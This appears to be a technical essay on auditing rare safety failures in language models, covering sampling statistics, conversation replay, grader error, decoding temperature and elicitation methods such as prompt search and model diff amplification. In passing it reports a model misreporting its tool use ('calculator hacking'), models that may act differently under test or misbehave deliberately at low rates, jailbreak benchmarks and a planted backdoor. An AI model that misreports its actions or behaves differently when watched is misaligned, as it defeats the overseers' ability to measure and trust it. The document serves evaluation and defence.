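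Repeated runs are the right choice when the claim concerns one prompt, such as an instruction that a company's software sends every night. They also suit a deployment with a short, fixed list of prompts. If a kiosk has 200 equally popular buttons and each sends the same text every time, the auditor can test all 200, so every run counts in full towards the bound.

An auditor comparing two versions of a model should give both the same prompts. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) does this with 200 prompts and eight responses per prompt from each version. Prompts that are hard for one version tend to be hard for the other, so much of the variation between prompts cancels in the difference between the two versions' scores.

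### Prompts that resemble each other

Different prompts can also be near-copies. Test writers often fill in a template or paraphrase a handful of requests, and the model tends to pass or fail all the prompts in such a family together. Kaur applies the same correction, grouping by family instead of by prompt. At ρ = 0.1, families of ten reduce the effective number of prompts by a factor of 1.9, and families of 25 by a factor of 3.4.

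Miller measured the effect for Anthropic models on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Allowing for the shared passages made the standard error three times larger, so the questions carried about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. On another reading test, RACE-H, the standard error grew by only 10%, so an auditor has to measure the correction for each test.

Published results often leave out what a reader would need to do this. Kaur's example is Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports that the model gave a response worse than a fixed refusal on 4 of 328 held-out prompts. That puts the share of such prompts between 0.33% and 3.09% at 95% confidence. But Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt, 1,640 in all, and the card does not give the number of bad responses. It mentions only that about half the samples for one of the four prompts were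 bad. Users receive individual responses, so a claim about deployment needs the rate of bad responses, which readers can't calculate from the card.

### Twenty-five ways to ask the same thing

The rewording experiment by Angell and colleagues, mentioned earlier, shows how little one wording can reveal about a request. Grok-3, the xAI model that wrote the 25 paraphrases, refused four of the 313 requests, which left 309 requests and 7,725 rewordings. They then estimated the failure probability of each wording with a method that needs far fewer samples than counting. For many requests, the worst rewording was several orders of magnitude more likely to fail than the original. These are the estimates for one of them:

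| Model | Original wording | Worst of 25 rewordings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Phi-4 | 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.19 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.45 |

A million runs of the original wording on Llama would have an 88% chance of producing no failures. But if users were equally likely to choose any of the 26 wordings, this request would fail at least 1% of the time, because the worst wording fails 28% of the time and so contributes 0.28/26, or about 1.1%, by itself.

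Picking the highest of 25 noisy estimates exaggerates the effect of rewording, but ordinary sampling confirms that the effect is real. Angell and colleagues took 100 of the requests and drew 100 answers to each. Llama failed at least once on 11% of the requests with the original wordings and on 61% with the worst rewordings. The figures rose from 5% to 31% for Phi-4 and from 17% to 64% for Qwen.

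Some of the published rewordings are milder than the originals, which might explain part of the increase. The requests were also all harmful, so the experiment is weak evidence about how much wording matters for an ordinary message to a support agent. Still, a benchmark with one wording per request samples only the requests, because its author chose each wording. If the auditor has to generate wordings, one new wording for each of many requests is better than 25 wordings for each of a few.

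### When test prompts differ from real ones

A test with no failures on one prompt distribution places no limit on the failure rate under another. Kaur argues that all the failures could come from a kind of prompt that is rare in the test but makes up most of the real traffic. An auditor therefore needs an assumption that links the two distributions. For example, if no kind of prompt is more than B times as common in use as in the test, the failure rate in use is at most B times the rate in the test. With B = 10, an upper bound of 3 in a million in the test becomes 3 in 100,000 in use.

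Kaur compared two standard collections of harmful prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. Prompts within the collections were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries, whether Kaur measured similarity by shared words or with a neural network. This is unsurprising, since the prompts were written to provoke failures. Kaur notes that they might be much closer to what real attackers send, but they are a poor basis for a claim about average use.

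### Replaying real conversations

A developer that already has an earlier model in use can take its prompts from that model's conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They picked user messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations, kept each conversation up to that message, and had the unreleased model write the next reply. A language model then graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including hateful content, invented facts and lies about the use of tools. After release, the same grader checked the new model's replies to actual users.

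The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, GPT-5 through GPT-5.4. It left out business customers, API use, conversations with attachments, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data, so the results describe only part of the traffic.

The researchers registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release. They then made the replay more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before any of them looked at the outcomes. They used the three earlier releases for retrospective tests.

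The study compares replay with two forecasts that need fewer resources. One uses OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", real prompts that had provoked failures. The other assumes that each rate is the same as for the previous model.

| Test | Replay | Alternative |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direction of change, large changes only | 12 of 13 (92%) | Challenging Prompts: 7 of 13 (54%) |
| Direction of change, all changes | 20 of 27 | Challenging Prompts: 16 of 27 |
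| Better rate forecast for GPT-5.4 | 6 of 9 categories | Challenging Prompts: 3 of 9 |
| Better rate forecast for GPT-5.4 | 11 of 20 categories | Previous rate: 9 of 20 |

The top row, the study's headline result, pools three launches and covers only disallowed content whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Three of the six misses for Challenging Prompts were in one category, extremism, where no model had failed on those prompts and they therefore predicted no change. Without extremism, the score is 9 of 10 against 7 of 10 for Challenging Prompts.

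Overall, replay was not significantly more accurate than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2 (p = 0.66). Replay was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but nobody knows before release which categories those will be, which is why a forecast is needed.

The forecasts tracked how common each failure was. Across 60 pairs of category and release, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and most forecasts were within a factor of two to five. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator and behaves as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4 and later measured 35.2, a factor of 21 higher. Using the previous model's rate of 11.0 as the forecast would have given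 an error of about a factor of three.

To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations, which removes any difference in the prompts. Most of the largest errors remained, so those errors came from differences between the replay software and the live system. With a perfect copy of the live system, the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold. The team suspects most of the mismatch came from a sampling pipeline it has since fixed.

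Tools are harder to reproduce, because the result of a search or a file edit depends on the state of the world, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm being studied. For coding tasks inside OpenAI, the researchers had a second model imitate the tools, with access to the original run, a copy of the code and records of past tool calls. Another model was then given a real run and an imitated one and had to pick the real one. It picked the imitation 49.5% of the time, close to chance, compared with 11.6% when the imitating model lacked those aids.

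Prompts also change over time. For a single model, the rate of a given failure often varied more from week to week than between successive models, although changes to OpenAI's system prompts may explain some of this. Recent conversations are probably a better sample than older ones, and developers have good reason to keep measuring after release.

Another advantage of replayed conversations is that they do not look like tests. When Williams and colleagues asked a model to classify transcripts, it labelled 5.1% of replayed conversations and 5.4% of real ones as evaluations, compared with at least 98.9% for each group of conventional tests. Any bound fails if the model behaves differently under test than in use. *Frontier Models Can Take Actions at Low Probabilities* examines whether models can deliberately misbehave at low rates.

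Outside auditors have no access to ChatGPT's logs. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tried the same method on about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. On average, the forecasts were within a factor of about three of the real rates, compared with a factor of under two using OpenAI's own recent data. When the grader could not see the model's reasoning, which outsiders also cannot see, the average error for misalignment categories rose only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold. But errors in the six categories most closely tied to agents and tools were about 37 times larger than in the rest. About two thirds of the WildChat sample had no more than two user messages, so it contains little that resembles an agent's work.

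The method is very unlikely to detect the failures that matter most here, as Williams and colleagues acknowledge. A catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million. Their search for new kinds of misbehaviour is even less sensitive. It assumes that the audit will notice anything that occurs at least ten times in 700,000 conversations, which covers only failures more common than about 1 in 35,000.

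Replaying past conversations is still the best source of prompts for a claim about average use. But replay errors have little to do with sample size, so a confidence bound does not account for them. If a replay with no failures gave a bound of 3 in a million, but the replay software understated the rate by a factor of 21, the true rate could be as high as about 6 in 100,000. An auditor who certifies a model from replayed conversations should add a margin based on the size of the errors in earlier forecasts.

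### What grader mistakes do to the count

Graders make mistakes in both directions. The sensitivity s is the share of real failures that the grader flags, and the false-alarm rate f is the share of harmless outputs that it flags. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the standard relationship:

flagged rate = s·P + f·(1 − P)

If the true failure rate is 10⁻⁵ and the grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, a million runs will contain about ten real failures. The grader will flag about nine of them, along with about 1,000 harmless outputs. Fewer than 1% of the flags will be real failures, so an auditor who reported the raw count would overstate the failure rate about a hundredfold.

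*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating s and f from outputs that people have also labelled, then using them to correct the raw rate. This works well for common failures but not for rare ones. The number of false alarms varies by about 32 between tests of this size by chance alone, enough to hide the nine real failures even if the auditor knows f exactly.

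Having people read every flagged output works much better. At a minute each, reading 1,000 flagged outputs takes about 17 hours. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) shows why this review is necessary. People who checked outputs flagged by a standard safety grader found many false alarms, and several other graders did little better than chance on the same outputs.

Human review removes the false alarms but cannot recover the failures that the grader missed. If the reviewers clear every flag, the test is clean, but each run had only a 0.9P chance of producing a failure that anyone would see. The upper bound is therefore

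3 / (0.9n)

or 3.3 in a million after a million runs. Certifying 10⁻⁶ takes 3.3 million runs instead of 3 million.

If the grader catches 90% of failures, allowing for the ones it misses raises the bound only slightly. A grader that catches all of 29 known failures has a sensitivity above 90% at 95% confidence. The certificate then rests on two uncertain claims, one about the grader and one about the model, and to keep the total chance of error at 5% the auditor can allow 2.5% for each. The grader must then catch all of 36 known failures, and the bound rises to about 4.1/n.

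The known failures also have to resemble the ones that the test might produce. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that changing only the style of outputs made safety graders miss up to 24 percentage points more of the harmful ones. A drop in sensitivity from 90% to 66% would raise the bound from 3.3/n to 4.5/n, which an auditor could accept. A kind of failure that the grader never flags is more dangerous, because the grader's sensitivity to it is zero and no number of clean runs can bound how often it occurs.

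A quality gate can miss defects for mundane reasons. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that takes food and drink orders, in work for the company Lumivate. Its automatic quality gate passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but human reviewers found 23 distinct defects in them. The fault was mainly outside the grading model, which had noted a suspected bug in 125 of a set of 220 conversations. The developers had connected the gate only to crashes and a few fixed checks, so these notes had no effect.

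An auditor can catch a mistake like this by planting known failures and checking that the whole pipeline labels them as failures. Some of the planted failures should depend on several messages together, as did many of the defects that Zhang and colleagues describe, such as an order that no longer matched the customer's confirmation. For the retailer's rule, a short program may be a better grader than a language model. If the agent issues every denial through a software tool, the program only has to check the log for an earlier order lookup.

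### Long tasks

An agent that works through a long task has many chances to fail. At a risk of 10⁻⁵ per step, a task of 500 steps fails with probability

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁵)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.5%

or about once in 200 tasks. Williams and colleagues put a typical agentic run at up to hundreds of tool calls, so 500 steps is not far-fetched. To keep the risk per task below 10⁻⁶, the risk per step would have to be below 2 × 10⁻⁹.

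This calculation assumes that every step has the same independent risk of failure. If failures cluster, so that one bad task contains, say, fifty of them, fewer tasks fail for the same average risk per step. The number of steps times the average risk per step is still an upper bound on the risk per task, because the chance of at least one failure cannot exceed the expected number of failures.

However, the auditor cannot count the steps as separate trials, because each step depends on the ones before it. A wrong assumption at step 10 can spoil every later step. A clean test of 3,000 tasks supports a bound of 10⁻³ per task, and the 1.5 million steps inside those tasks do not tighten that bound without further assumptions. Kaur likewise counts a hundred messages from an expert human tester as one trial if each message is based on the last reply.

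Grader errors also accumulate over the steps. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per step, the grader would flag 39% of harmless 500-step tasks, and people would have to review more than 1,000 of the 3,000 tasks. The runs also cost far more. At 4.4 cents a step, one task costs $22, so a clean test costs about $66,000 for a threshold of 10⁻³ per task and about $66 million for 10⁻⁶.

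## Choosing the temperature for the test

Even with good prompts and a good grader, a test measures the wrong failure rate unless it uses the same temperature as the deployed system. The error can reach a factor of thousands. Auditors may still be tempted to use greedy decoding because it makes tests easier to repeat, or a high temperature because rare failures turn up sooner.

### A single token at several temperatures

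In the simplest case the model has two possible first tokens, and one of them always leads to a failure. Dividing the scores by T raises the odds of the bad token to the power 1/T:

odds at temperature T = (odds at temperature 1)^(1/T)

The table applies this to a bad token that is very unlikely at temperature 1 and to one that is the model's first choice.

| Temperature | Unlikely bad token | Likely bad token |
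| --- | --- | --- |
| Greedy | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.69 |
| 0.7 | 1.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.64 |
| 1 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.60 |
| 1.5 | 2.2 × 10⁻³ | 0.57 |

Suppose an auditor runs the first model 30,000 times at temperature 0.5, sees no failures and certifies a failure rate below 10⁻⁴. The test had a 99.97% chance of showing no failures. If the company then deploys the model at temperature 1.5, the model will fail about once in 465 runs, more than 20 times the certified limit.

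Lowering the temperature makes the most probable token more probable, whether or not it is harmful. The second model fails in 60% of runs at temperature 1 and in every run under greedy decoding.

Real traffic contains both kinds of prompt. If 1 prompt in 1,000 has the likely bad token and the others have the unlikely one, lowering the temperature from 1.5 to 1 cuts the average failure rate from 27 to 7.0 in 10,000. Lowering it to 0.7 cuts the rate further, to 6.4, but greedy decoding raises it to 10.

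### Why whole answers behave differently

The software applies the temperature separately at every token, so the failure probability of a whole answer at one temperature does not determine its value at another. The value also depends, for instance, on how the probability is divided among bad tokens. If 100 different bad first tokens have a probability of one in a million each, the total at temperature 1 is again 10⁻⁴. At 0.5 the total falls to 10⁻¹⁰, a hundred times lower than for a single bad token with probability 10⁻⁴ at temperature 1. At 1.5 it rises to about 1%, nearly five times the probability for that single token.

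Raising the temperature can also make a harmful answer less likely. Suppose that, at temperature 1, a token with probability 10⁻⁴ starts the failure, and each of the next 50 tokens has a 1% chance of making the answer harmless. The failure probability rises from about 6 in 100,000 at temperature 1 to 22 in 100,000 at temperature 1.5, then falls to 8 in 100,000 at temperature 2 and 1.5 in 100,000 at temperature 2.5. An auditor who tested only at temperatures 1 and 2 would miss the peak between them.

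Nazeri and colleagues report lower bounds on the failure probability of single prompts to real models. For one prompt to Phi-4, the bound rose from about 4 × 10⁻³⁴ at temperature 0.4 to 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ at 1.0. For a prompt to Llama-3.2-3B, it fell from about 10⁻⁶ to 2 × 10⁻⁸ over the same range. The fall is weak evidence that the model's actual failure probability fell, because each bound counts only the harmful answers that a short search found.

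### When truncation makes a probability zero

In the earlier example of the unlikely bad token, suppose top-p is 0.999. At temperature 1, the good token has a probability of 0.9999, which exceeds the top-p threshold by itself, so the software discards the bad token and the failure probability is exactly zero. At temperature 1.5, the good token's probability falls to 0.9978, which is below the threshold, so the software keeps the bad token too and the failure rate rises to about 1 in 465.

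This jump occurs in software that applies the temperature before top-p. If the software applies top-p first, it discards the bad token at every temperature. Two systems with identical settings can have very different failure rates because of this order, so an auditor should record it.

Truncation can also remove the safe answer. When the bad token is the likely one, a top-p of 0.5 keeps only that token, and failure becomes certain. Top-k has a different weakness, because it selects tokens by rank, however improbable they are. In one experiment, Nazeri and colleagues found a very improbable token that consistently ranked in the top ten, and the model gave harmful answers after it. A top-k of 10 would have kept that token.

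### One greedy answer against 10,000 samples

Researchers have known for some years that decoding settings affect safety. In 2023, Huang and colleagues showed that a search over these settings alone could make open models answer harmful requests. Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn argued in 2025 that tests of alignment, and of whether a model has really unlearned something, should examine the distribution of answers. The experiment by Angell and colleagues on 313 harmful requests, mentioned earlier, shows how much a single greedy answer can miss. These are the shares of requests with at least one failure:

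| Model | One greedy answer | 10,000 samples at temperature 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

With greedy decoding, the last four models had five, five, three and one failures, which is too few to rank them. Sampling separates the models, but their order can depend on the number of samples. Llama-3.1-8B failed on fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but on more after about 1,000 samples per request. This is probably because Llama has more requests with a very small chance of failure, while Qwen has more with a moderate chance. If so, Llama would be safer than Qwen for someone who asks once or twice, but riskier for someone who keeps asking.

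The table's columns differ in the number of attempts as well as the temperature, so they do not show whether a single sampled answer is riskier than a greedy one. The chance of at least one failure in 10,000 runs is at most 10,000 times the average chance in one run, so the 74.0% for Llama implies only that the average failure rate at temperature 1 is at least about 1 in 13,500 per run. The true average is probably well above that minimum, but it could still be below the greedy rate of 1 in 63. The table does show that a safe greedy answer is poor evidence that a request can never produce a harmful one.

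*Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on seven models, including Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-12B. For each prompt that a model refused under greedy decoding, the researchers sampled ten answers at temperature 2.0, with truncation to keep the text readable. On average, 91.9% of the sampled answers were still coherent refusals. But between 14.5% and 38.2% of the prompts, depending on the model, received at least one coherent answer that was not a refusal.

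Few deployments run at a temperature of 2.0, and some of these changes may be harmless. A model should answer about half of the original 2,650 prompts, so refusing one of those under greedy decoding is itself a mistake.

Howard and colleagues' remedy combines greedy decoding with sampling. The software first decodes a few tokens greedily. If they look like the start of a refusal, it continues greedily and returns the answer. Otherwise, it discards them and samples a fresh answer. This preserved 98.3% of greedy refusals at temperature 2.0. An auditor would have to test the combined procedure, because a purely greedy or purely sampled test would measure a different system. The method also doesn't help when the greedy answer is harmful.

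Taking many samples per request also magnifies the grader's mistakes. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 undisguised harmful requests to Llama 2-7B. With one answer per request, none counted as a failure. With 100 answers per request at temperature 0.8, a keyword grader counted all 50 requests as failures, and a language model counted 25. The keyword grader flags every answer that lacks a listed refusal phrase, including incoherent or irrelevant text, and one such answer in a hundred is enough for the request to count as a failure. The language model's count may also include false alarms.

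### How often the verdict changes

A typical safety benchmark takes one answer per prompt. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, tested how much the verdict depends on which answer is sampled. Four open models each answered 876 harmful requests at four temperatures, with five random seeds per temperature, giving 70,080 answers. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. A prompt "flips" if its five answers at one temperature do not all get the same label.

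| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3 8B | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 9.2% | 12.0% | 7.8% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 15.4% | 17.6% | 13.9% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 20.1% | 18.6% | 16.8% |
| 1.0 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% | 19.4% |

The first row should be zero, since temperature 0 meant greedy decoding, which the seed doesn't affect. Larsen found two reasons why it isn't. First, the text itself varied, probably because of the batching effect mentioned earlier. All five answers were identical for 73.4% of the prompts to Llama, but for only 17.6% of those to Qwen 2.5.

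Second, the grader ran at its default temperature of 1.0 and sometimes gave different labels to identical text. This happened for 1 of the 643 Llama prompts with five identical answers, and for 9 of the 154 for Qwen 2.5. At least 9 of Qwen 2.5's 81 flips at temperature 0 therefore came from the grader alone. If the grader were equally inconsistent on the remaining prompts, it would account for about 50 of the 81. For Llama, the same calculation gives one or two flips out of about 45, so most of Llama's flips seem to come from real changes in the text. Larsen could not run this check on the other two models.

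A flip is also broader than a failure, because it includes a change from refusal to a hedged answer. Over all 20 answers to a prompt, 24.9% of prompts flipped under the three labels, but only 11.4% did if partial compliance counts as a refusal. Vague rules probably add to the total, since requests to reproduce copyrighted text were by far the least stable category and it is debatable which of those a model should refuse.

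The share of fully compliant answers did not rise with the rate of flipping, and was lowest at temperature 1.0, at 3.0%. Larsen suggests that answers at higher temperatures were less coherent and so less likely to engage with the request, as in the derailment example above.

The study's best-known result is that, for about 7.5% of prompts, the label of a single answer from Llama 3.1 8B differed from the majority label for answers to the same prompt. This figure pools the four temperatures and uses Llama 3.1 70B as the grader. The rate was 1.3% with greedy decoding and 9.7% at temperature 1.0.

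Agreement with the majority label is the wrong standard for rare failures. If a prompt fails in 10% of runs, the majority label is a refusal, so a single refusal counts as a correct judgement. Larsen recommends at least three samples per prompt, but three samples would miss that failure 73% of the time. Similarly, the low error rate of greedy decoding shows that one greedy answer usually matches other greedy answers, but it is not evidence about how the same model behaves at temperature 1.

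### Whether greedy tests create an illusion of safety

*Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) argues for a much stronger claim, that greedy tests systematically understate risk and do so most for the most capable models. Its main safety results compare one greedy answer with eight sampled answers to prompts from standard collections of attacks. Its "illusion index" is the gap between the two failure rates divided by the sampled rate.

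| Model | Greedy answer fails | Any of eight fails | Gap | Illusion index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phi-2 | 60% | 75% | 15 points | 0.20 |
| Vicuna-7B | 52% | 70% | 18 points | 0.26 |
| Mistral-7B | 30% | 55% | 25 points | 0.45 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 19% | 45% | 26 points | 0.58 |
| Mixtral-8×7B | 13% | 40% | 27 points | 0.68 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6% | 32% | 26 points | 0.81 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 3% | 28% | 25 points | 0.89 |

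These numbers are poor evidence. The paper describes them as results "in our simulations" and reports no prompt count or confidence intervals for its safety experiments. Even taken at face value, they do not show that greedy testing misses more in better models. The gap stays between 25 and 27 points over the last five rows, and the index rises because that gap is divided by a shrinking total. An auditor who used only the greedy column would also have ranked the seven models correctly, since both measures put them in the same order.

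The comparison again sets one greedy answer against eight sampled ones. If 28% of prompts fail at least once in eight draws, a single draw fails between 3.5% and 28% of the time. DeepSeek's greedy rate of 3% could be nearly right for a user who asks once, or too low by a factor of about nine. For Phi-2, the single-draw rate is between about 9% and 75%, so its greedy rate of 60% might be too high.

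Joshi and colleagues also prove that if the greedy answer is safe but harmful answers have a total probability of at least ε, then k samples contain a failure with probability at least 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. With ε at 1% and 16 samples, this lower bound is 15%, while the greedy test gives a failure rate of zero. The proof is correct, but it covers only prompts with a safe greedy answer. When the greedy answer is harmful, the greedy test gives a failure rate of 100% for a prompt that might fail in only 60% of sampled runs.

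So greedy tests miss a great deal, and Angell and colleagues provide much better evidence of this than *Stochastic CHAOS* does. But the claims that such tests always make a model look safer than it is, and that the problem grows as models become more capable, are too strong.

### Nobody asks 10,000 times

The repeated-sampling results matter even though no ordinary user sends one harmful request 10,000 times. Repetition is a way to measure a small probability, and the same probability applies when 10,000 people ask once each. The 74% for Llama does not, however, describe any ordinary user's experience of the model.

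Many failures also need far fewer attempts. In Larsen's data, 454 of the 3,504 combinations of model and prompt produced full compliance at least once in 20 answers. For half of these, the expected number of attempts before the first compliant answer was two or fewer. A user who presses "regenerate" a few times could therefore get a compliant answer, and so could software that draws several answers and picks one. The expected number is low partly because 20 answers rarely reveal failures with a probability much below 5%.

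The objection does succeed against using the share of requests that ever fail in a claim about average use, where both the request and the failure may be rare. If one message in 10,000 is a request that can fail, and each has a 1-in-10,000 chance of failing, such messages add only 10⁻⁸ to the average failure rate. The share is still a sensible measure for a claim about determined users, who can retry until the model fails.

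### Which settings to test

To certify a system, the auditor should estimate its failure rate at its deployed settings, including temperature, truncation and any penalty on repeated words. If the deployed system decodes greedily, the test should too. Leaving the settings at their defaults is risky because defaults differ. In the studies above, the default temperature was 0.8 in Ollama, a program for running open models, and 1.0 for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

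Some services let the customer choose the temperature. If the provider knows how often customers use each value, the auditor can draw a temperature for each run in the same proportions, just as with prompts, and the bound covers the average over that mix. To support a promise that holds at every permitted setting, the auditor has to test each one separately. With three settings and a total error of 5%, each test has to use a 1.7% error level, which takes about 4.1 million runs per setting with no failures for a threshold of 10⁻⁶. The failure rate can peak between two tested values, so the provider should offer only the tested ones.

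Higher temperatures make failures easier to find. In the first example of this section, the bad token turns up about once in 465 runs at temperature 1.5 and once in 10,000 at temperature 1, so a search at 1.5 needs about one-twentieth as many runs. Without truncation, changing the temperature between positive values never turns a positive probability into zero, so a failure found at 1.5 is also possible at 1. To estimate how often it happens at the deployed settings, the auditor can run the prompt again at those settings, or reweight the high-temperature samples by how likely each answer would be at those settings. Reweighting requires the token probabilities, and it works only if the high-temperature settings can produce every failing answer that the deployed ones can.

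A test that finds no failures at a high temperature cannot replace a test at the deployed settings, because raising the temperature makes some failures less likely. These include failures that are the model's most likely output and long harmful answers that a few stray tokens would spoil.

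## Searching for rare behaviour, and what a find proves

An auditor can make a rare failure appear sooner by raising the temperature, looking for prompts that provoke the failure, or altering the model so that it fails more often. Such a deliberate search is called elicitation. Because the search favours prompts that are likely to fail, the share of failures it records does not estimate the failure rate in use.

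### Searching through prompts

The simplest search is to run each prompt many times, which needs only ordinary access to the model. This seldom finds very rare failures, so most searches also vary the prompt, usually with a second model that proposes and refines test scenarios. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) trained models to find prompts that elicit a chosen behaviour.

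The largest public collection of results comes from the non-profit lab Transluce. In *WeirdChat*, Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues (2026) searched six open-weight models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemma 4 31B, for behaviours that a single user message can trigger. One of their methods generates and tests many prompts using only the model's answers, while the other evolves prompts towards a behaviour and needs access to the model's internals. The researchers found more than 1,300 patterns of behaviour and resampled each one to estimate its rate. The rates ranged from 1% of responses to nearly all of them, so the catalogue gives little evidence about failures that occur once in a million responses.

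Searches also exploit mistakes in the grader. An early version of the WeirdChat grader counted advice to put ice on the skin as encouraging self-harm, and the search found such answers. Chowdhury and colleagues had people review the answers it found, and revised the grading rules until the grader agreed with the reviewers.

A search for very rare failures has another difficulty, which a Transluce talk, *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, describes as a sparse reward. If a rewording raises a prompt's failure probability from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁶, a thousand runs will almost certainly show no failures before or after, and the search cannot tell that it has made progress. Transluce's remedy is a "propensity bound", which uses answers from a separate proposal model. Bounds of this type usually come from Jensen's inequality. If the proposal model q writes only failing answers, then

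log p(x) ≥ average of [ log Pr(y | x) − log q(y) ], over answers y drawn from q

Suppose a prompt has two failing answers, with probabilities 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁸, and the proposal model writes each of them half the time. The right-hand side is then 2 × 10⁻⁷, while the true failure probability is 1.01 × 10⁻⁶. The bound is only about a fifth of the true value, but the search can use it as a number to improve. Computing it requires the target model's token probabilities.

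Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, search for categories of ordinary queries, rather than single prompts, that lead a model to break a given rule. Each category is a short description, such as queries in Chinese about family roles. One model proposes categories, another writes realistic queries that fit them, and a third scores how badly the target model's answers break the rule. A filter marks down queries that openly ask for bad behaviour. Across seven models and 12 rules, both of their search algorithms found categories that led to worse violations than those found by random sampling with the same number of queries. In one case, questions about the future of technology were far more likely to produce predictions of AI rule over humanity if they were in Chinese and asked for a sequential list. The method needs only the target's answers,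 so it also worked on closed models such as Claude Opus 4.1.

### Amplifying the difference between two versions

A developer who has just trained a new version of a model wants to know what else the training changed. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025) makes such changes easier to see. At each token, the software computes the raw scores from the old and the new version and samples from

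amplified score = new score + α × (new score − old score)

At temperature 1, this multiplies each token's new probability by (new probability / old probability)^α and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. If training raised a token's probability from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴, an α of 1 raises it further, to about 1%. The effect compounds because the software repeats the step at every token.

| Test | Ordinary sampling | Amplified sampling | α |
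| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 1B, trained on medical advice of which 5% was bad | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 | 0.3 |
| OLMo 2 1B, 5% of the way through a training run | 0 in 50,000 | 1 in 25 | 20 |
| A model with a planted backdoor, without its trigger | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 | 1 |

The middle row is the most useful to a developer. By the end of that training run, the model complied with the harmful request in about 1 of 100 ordinary samples. Amplification revealed the change while ordinary sampling still showed nothing.

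The method needs the scores of both versions, so only a model's developer can use it unless the model is open and its earlier version is public. It also misses any failure that is equally likely in both versions, because the ratio is then 1 and there is nothing to amplify. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* uses a similar decoding method to look for implanted behaviours. Goodfire warns that amplification detects behaviours but would overestimate how common they are. The 1 in 30 is the failure rate of an artificial mixture that no customer will use, so the auditor still has to check whether the real model can produce the same answer.

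### What one find proves

A confirmed failure at the deployed settings proves that the behaviour can occur there. Its probability is harder to estimate, because the auditor picked the prompt for having failed. Suppose a search runs 100,000 prompts ten times each, and every prompt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on each run. Four or five prompts will fail at least twice, and their search results alone would suggest a failure probability of 20% or more. The auditor should discard the runs that led to the find and test that prompt again. Three failures in 100 fresh runs give a lower bound of about 0.8% on the prompt's failure probability, at 95% confidence.

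An auditor with access to the token probabilities needs only one failing answer to put a lower bound on a prompt's failure probability. The failure probability is the sum of the probabilities of all failing answers, so it is at least the probability of this one. The answer can come from ordinary sampling, an amplified model or a person typing it in, provided that the auditor computes its probability at the deployed settings.

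This bound is tiny for a long answer, as in the earlier example of 200 tokens at 0.9 each. But if the answer breaks the rule within its first 30 tokens, and nothing later can undo that, only those 30 tokens count and the bound rises to about 4%.

### Adding up the bad branches

Nazeri and colleagues turn this into a systematic procedure on the tree of possible answers described earlier. The grader must be able to label partial answers, and an answer that has failed must stay failed whatever follows. For the support agent, the software might find two ways to deny a refund without looking up the order:

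| Branch | Token probabilities | Probability of the branch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | 0.02 × 0.3 | 0.0060 |
| Second | 0.6 × 0.001 × 0.5 | 0.0003 |
| Total | | 0.0063 |

The agent therefore fails on this prompt at least 0.63% of the time.

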